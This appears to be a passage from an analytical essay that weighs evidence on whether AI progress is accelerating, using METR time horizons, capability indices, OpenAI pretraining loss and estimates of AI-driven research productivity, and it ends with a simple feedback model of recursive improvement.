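| METR's time horizon | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 2.1 (in logarithms) | 2024 |
| Anthropic's AECI | about 15 points a year | 29 points a year | 1.9 | October 2025 |
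| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | 7.1 | February 2026 |

The change in 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight curves to the early part of each data series, using them to predict the next six months, then adding more data and repeating the test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date.

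Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on each of the three, so the test doesn't establish the exact shape of growth.

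The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

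The change at Anthropic came a year later. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024), argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, and that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the same shift to large-scale reasoning training, arriving later. We can check the timing roughly against Epoch AI's public scores:

| Company | First period | Points a year | Second period | Points a year |
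|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sept 2024 to Aug 2025 | 14.8 | Aug 2025 to Apr 2026 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Feb 2024 to Sept 2025 | 12.9 | Sept 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 |

These rates use only the first and last model in each period, and a score can easily be off by two or three points. OpenAI's small rise could be noise, but Anthropic's is probably real. If AI assistance were the main cause, we would expect OpenAI to have sped up too, unless its models were less useful for research or it used them less. So nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure refers to what keeps the pace high now.

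### Time horizons

A tenfold rise each year means that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with 7.6 months at the earlier threefold rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports these rates and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep increasing the share of training compute they use for reinforcement learning so quickly. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising the share to 10 per cent. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, the amount can only double before it can grow no faster than total training compute.

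The doubling time doesn't depend much on how METR handles its human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

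But equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this easier range in early 2025, with a horizon of 59 minutes. The small difference in difficulty within that range therefore can't explain the fast growth since then, but it may have made earlier progress look faster than it was.

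These measures also need harder tasks, because an agent that passes almost every task has no measurable horizon. METR says scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The data could therefore become less informative as the feedback gets stronger.

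### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The steepest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the log-perplexity of a model before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before.

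Steady growth in computing power wouldn't produce this. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, multiplying computing power by the same factor every year cuts the loss by the same percentage every year, so the absolute fall gets slightly smaller. Either OpenAI increased its training compute much faster than before, or it found better methods or data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to separate these explanations.

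*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then caught up by applying two years of ordinary human research at once. The numbers are consistent with this. Spread evenly, the whole fall since 2022 is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up its backlog of ideas, whereas the fall should continue if strong feedback from AI is the cause.

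The measurements may also be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI's sample of code is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose by 27 points. Techkoll reports that the ECI stayed on its trend when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. A sevenfold change in one measure therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the other.

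### How much faster do researchers work?

Companies also publish figures on how much research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic may have handed Claude the easiest work first, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how fast the research is progressing.

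Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold rise in code per engineer and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) uses the rise to estimate the gain in research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives a productivity multiplier of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the multiplier falls to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5.

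Workers' estimates of how much they gain from AI vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain that spring and about a twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls in October. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even the fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that staff without AI would have to work four times as fast to keep up.

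People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment that Kwa describes, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI tools are now much better, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more research labour METR's doubling would require. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each provided half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software research, as Davidson and Houlden also assume, tripling the speed of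 software progress with no extra computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

The same assumptions let us work forwards from each estimate of labour productivity:

| Gain in labour productivity | Where it comes from | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | METR's survey | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2.8 | Kwa's formula | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
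| 9 | needed for a doubling | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold gain, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She finds it striking that staff report a twelvefold gain. The match is weak support, since METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's calculation already assumes that AI caused the doubling. Kwa's figure would explain only about a third of the doubling, but his estimate covers the spring and counts only coding, so the true gain in October was probably higher.

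### What else could be the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative to AI as an explanation, didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Several other explanations remain. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Better reinforcement learning, a larger model or a slow period before October 2025 could each make the recent trend look steeper. Training aimed at benchmark tasks could also do this while improving the models less at other tasks.

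These causes can also work together. Suppose AI lets researchers test five times as many ideas, and the company hires twice as many people to come up with them. If either change alone would have had little effect, there is no single correct way to divide the credit into percentages. It is more useful to ask how much slower progress would be if the company took away the AI tools and kept everything else. METR's 80 per cent is presumably an estimate of something like this, but nobody has run the experiment.

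### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra makes the larger claim that the acceleration could compound. If it does, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also shortened its timelines in November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast adds little independent support to the measurements.

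Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but estimates that the feedback from AI to its own progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple equation puts both sides on one scale. Let g be the pace of progress without help from AI, G the actual pace, and R the strength of the feedback, where 1 is enough to sustain itself. If AI adds R units of progress for each unit of actual progress, then

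G = g + RG, so G = g / (1 − R)

Naam's estimate puts R at 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster in the long run. METR's figures imply a higher R. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, so R is 0.4. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, R is 0.23, close to Naam's upper value. With 2.9, the highest of METR's alternatives, it is 0.52. Cunningham and colleagues compare a 9 per cent gain with a 15 per cent threshold, which corresponds to an R of 0.6.

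All of these estimates of R are below 1, but they aren't precise. The equation assumes that the pace has settled and that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. R is higher than estimated if the latest models haven't yet had time to affect their successors, and lower if a sudden gain in productivity has caused a temporary burst.

A doubled pace isn't enough for compounding. Cotra argues that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. A straight line after October 2025 would mean that AI's growing help roughly offsets the growing difficulty. An explosion requires the line to keep getting steeper, and one year of uncertain scores can't show whether it does.

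The public data up to mid-2026 support Naam on acceleration, since the best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 and by 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. But he wrote in September, before METR published its results from Anthropic's unreleased models and OpenAI published its loss. He also bases his estimate of the feedback on data from a period when people still led most of the research, and R could rise a great deal as AI takes over the rest. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

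### Data that would identify the feedback

To estimate R directly, we need to know the three effects that Cunningham and colleagues multiply together: the effect of better AI on research productivity, the effect of extra research on software, and the effect of better software on capability. A graph of capability over time combines these three effects with those of hiring and spending.

A trial with and without AI help would measure the first, but it is now hard to run because, according to Kwa, developers are reluctant to work without AI. Companies could instead record how researchers divide their time and how much useful code they produce, adjusting for verbose code and low-value projects. Benchmarks of AI research are a poor substitute so far. METR (2026) notes that most have either no human results for comparison or only results after 8 or 40 hours of work, and that their problems are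 often simpler than those at the leading companies.

The second would require companies to publish how much labour and experimental compute they put into research, alongside the improvements they found. The third requires scores for models trained with the same compute but different algorithms, including models the company never released. The date when staff first got access to each model also matters, because a model can start speeding up research long before its public release.

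A company could also give a new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, and compare how far each half gets on similar projects. This would estimate the effect of AI without relying on people's own sense of how productive they are. But it would miss any benefit that takes more than a month to appear, and the difference would be harder to detect if teams shared results.
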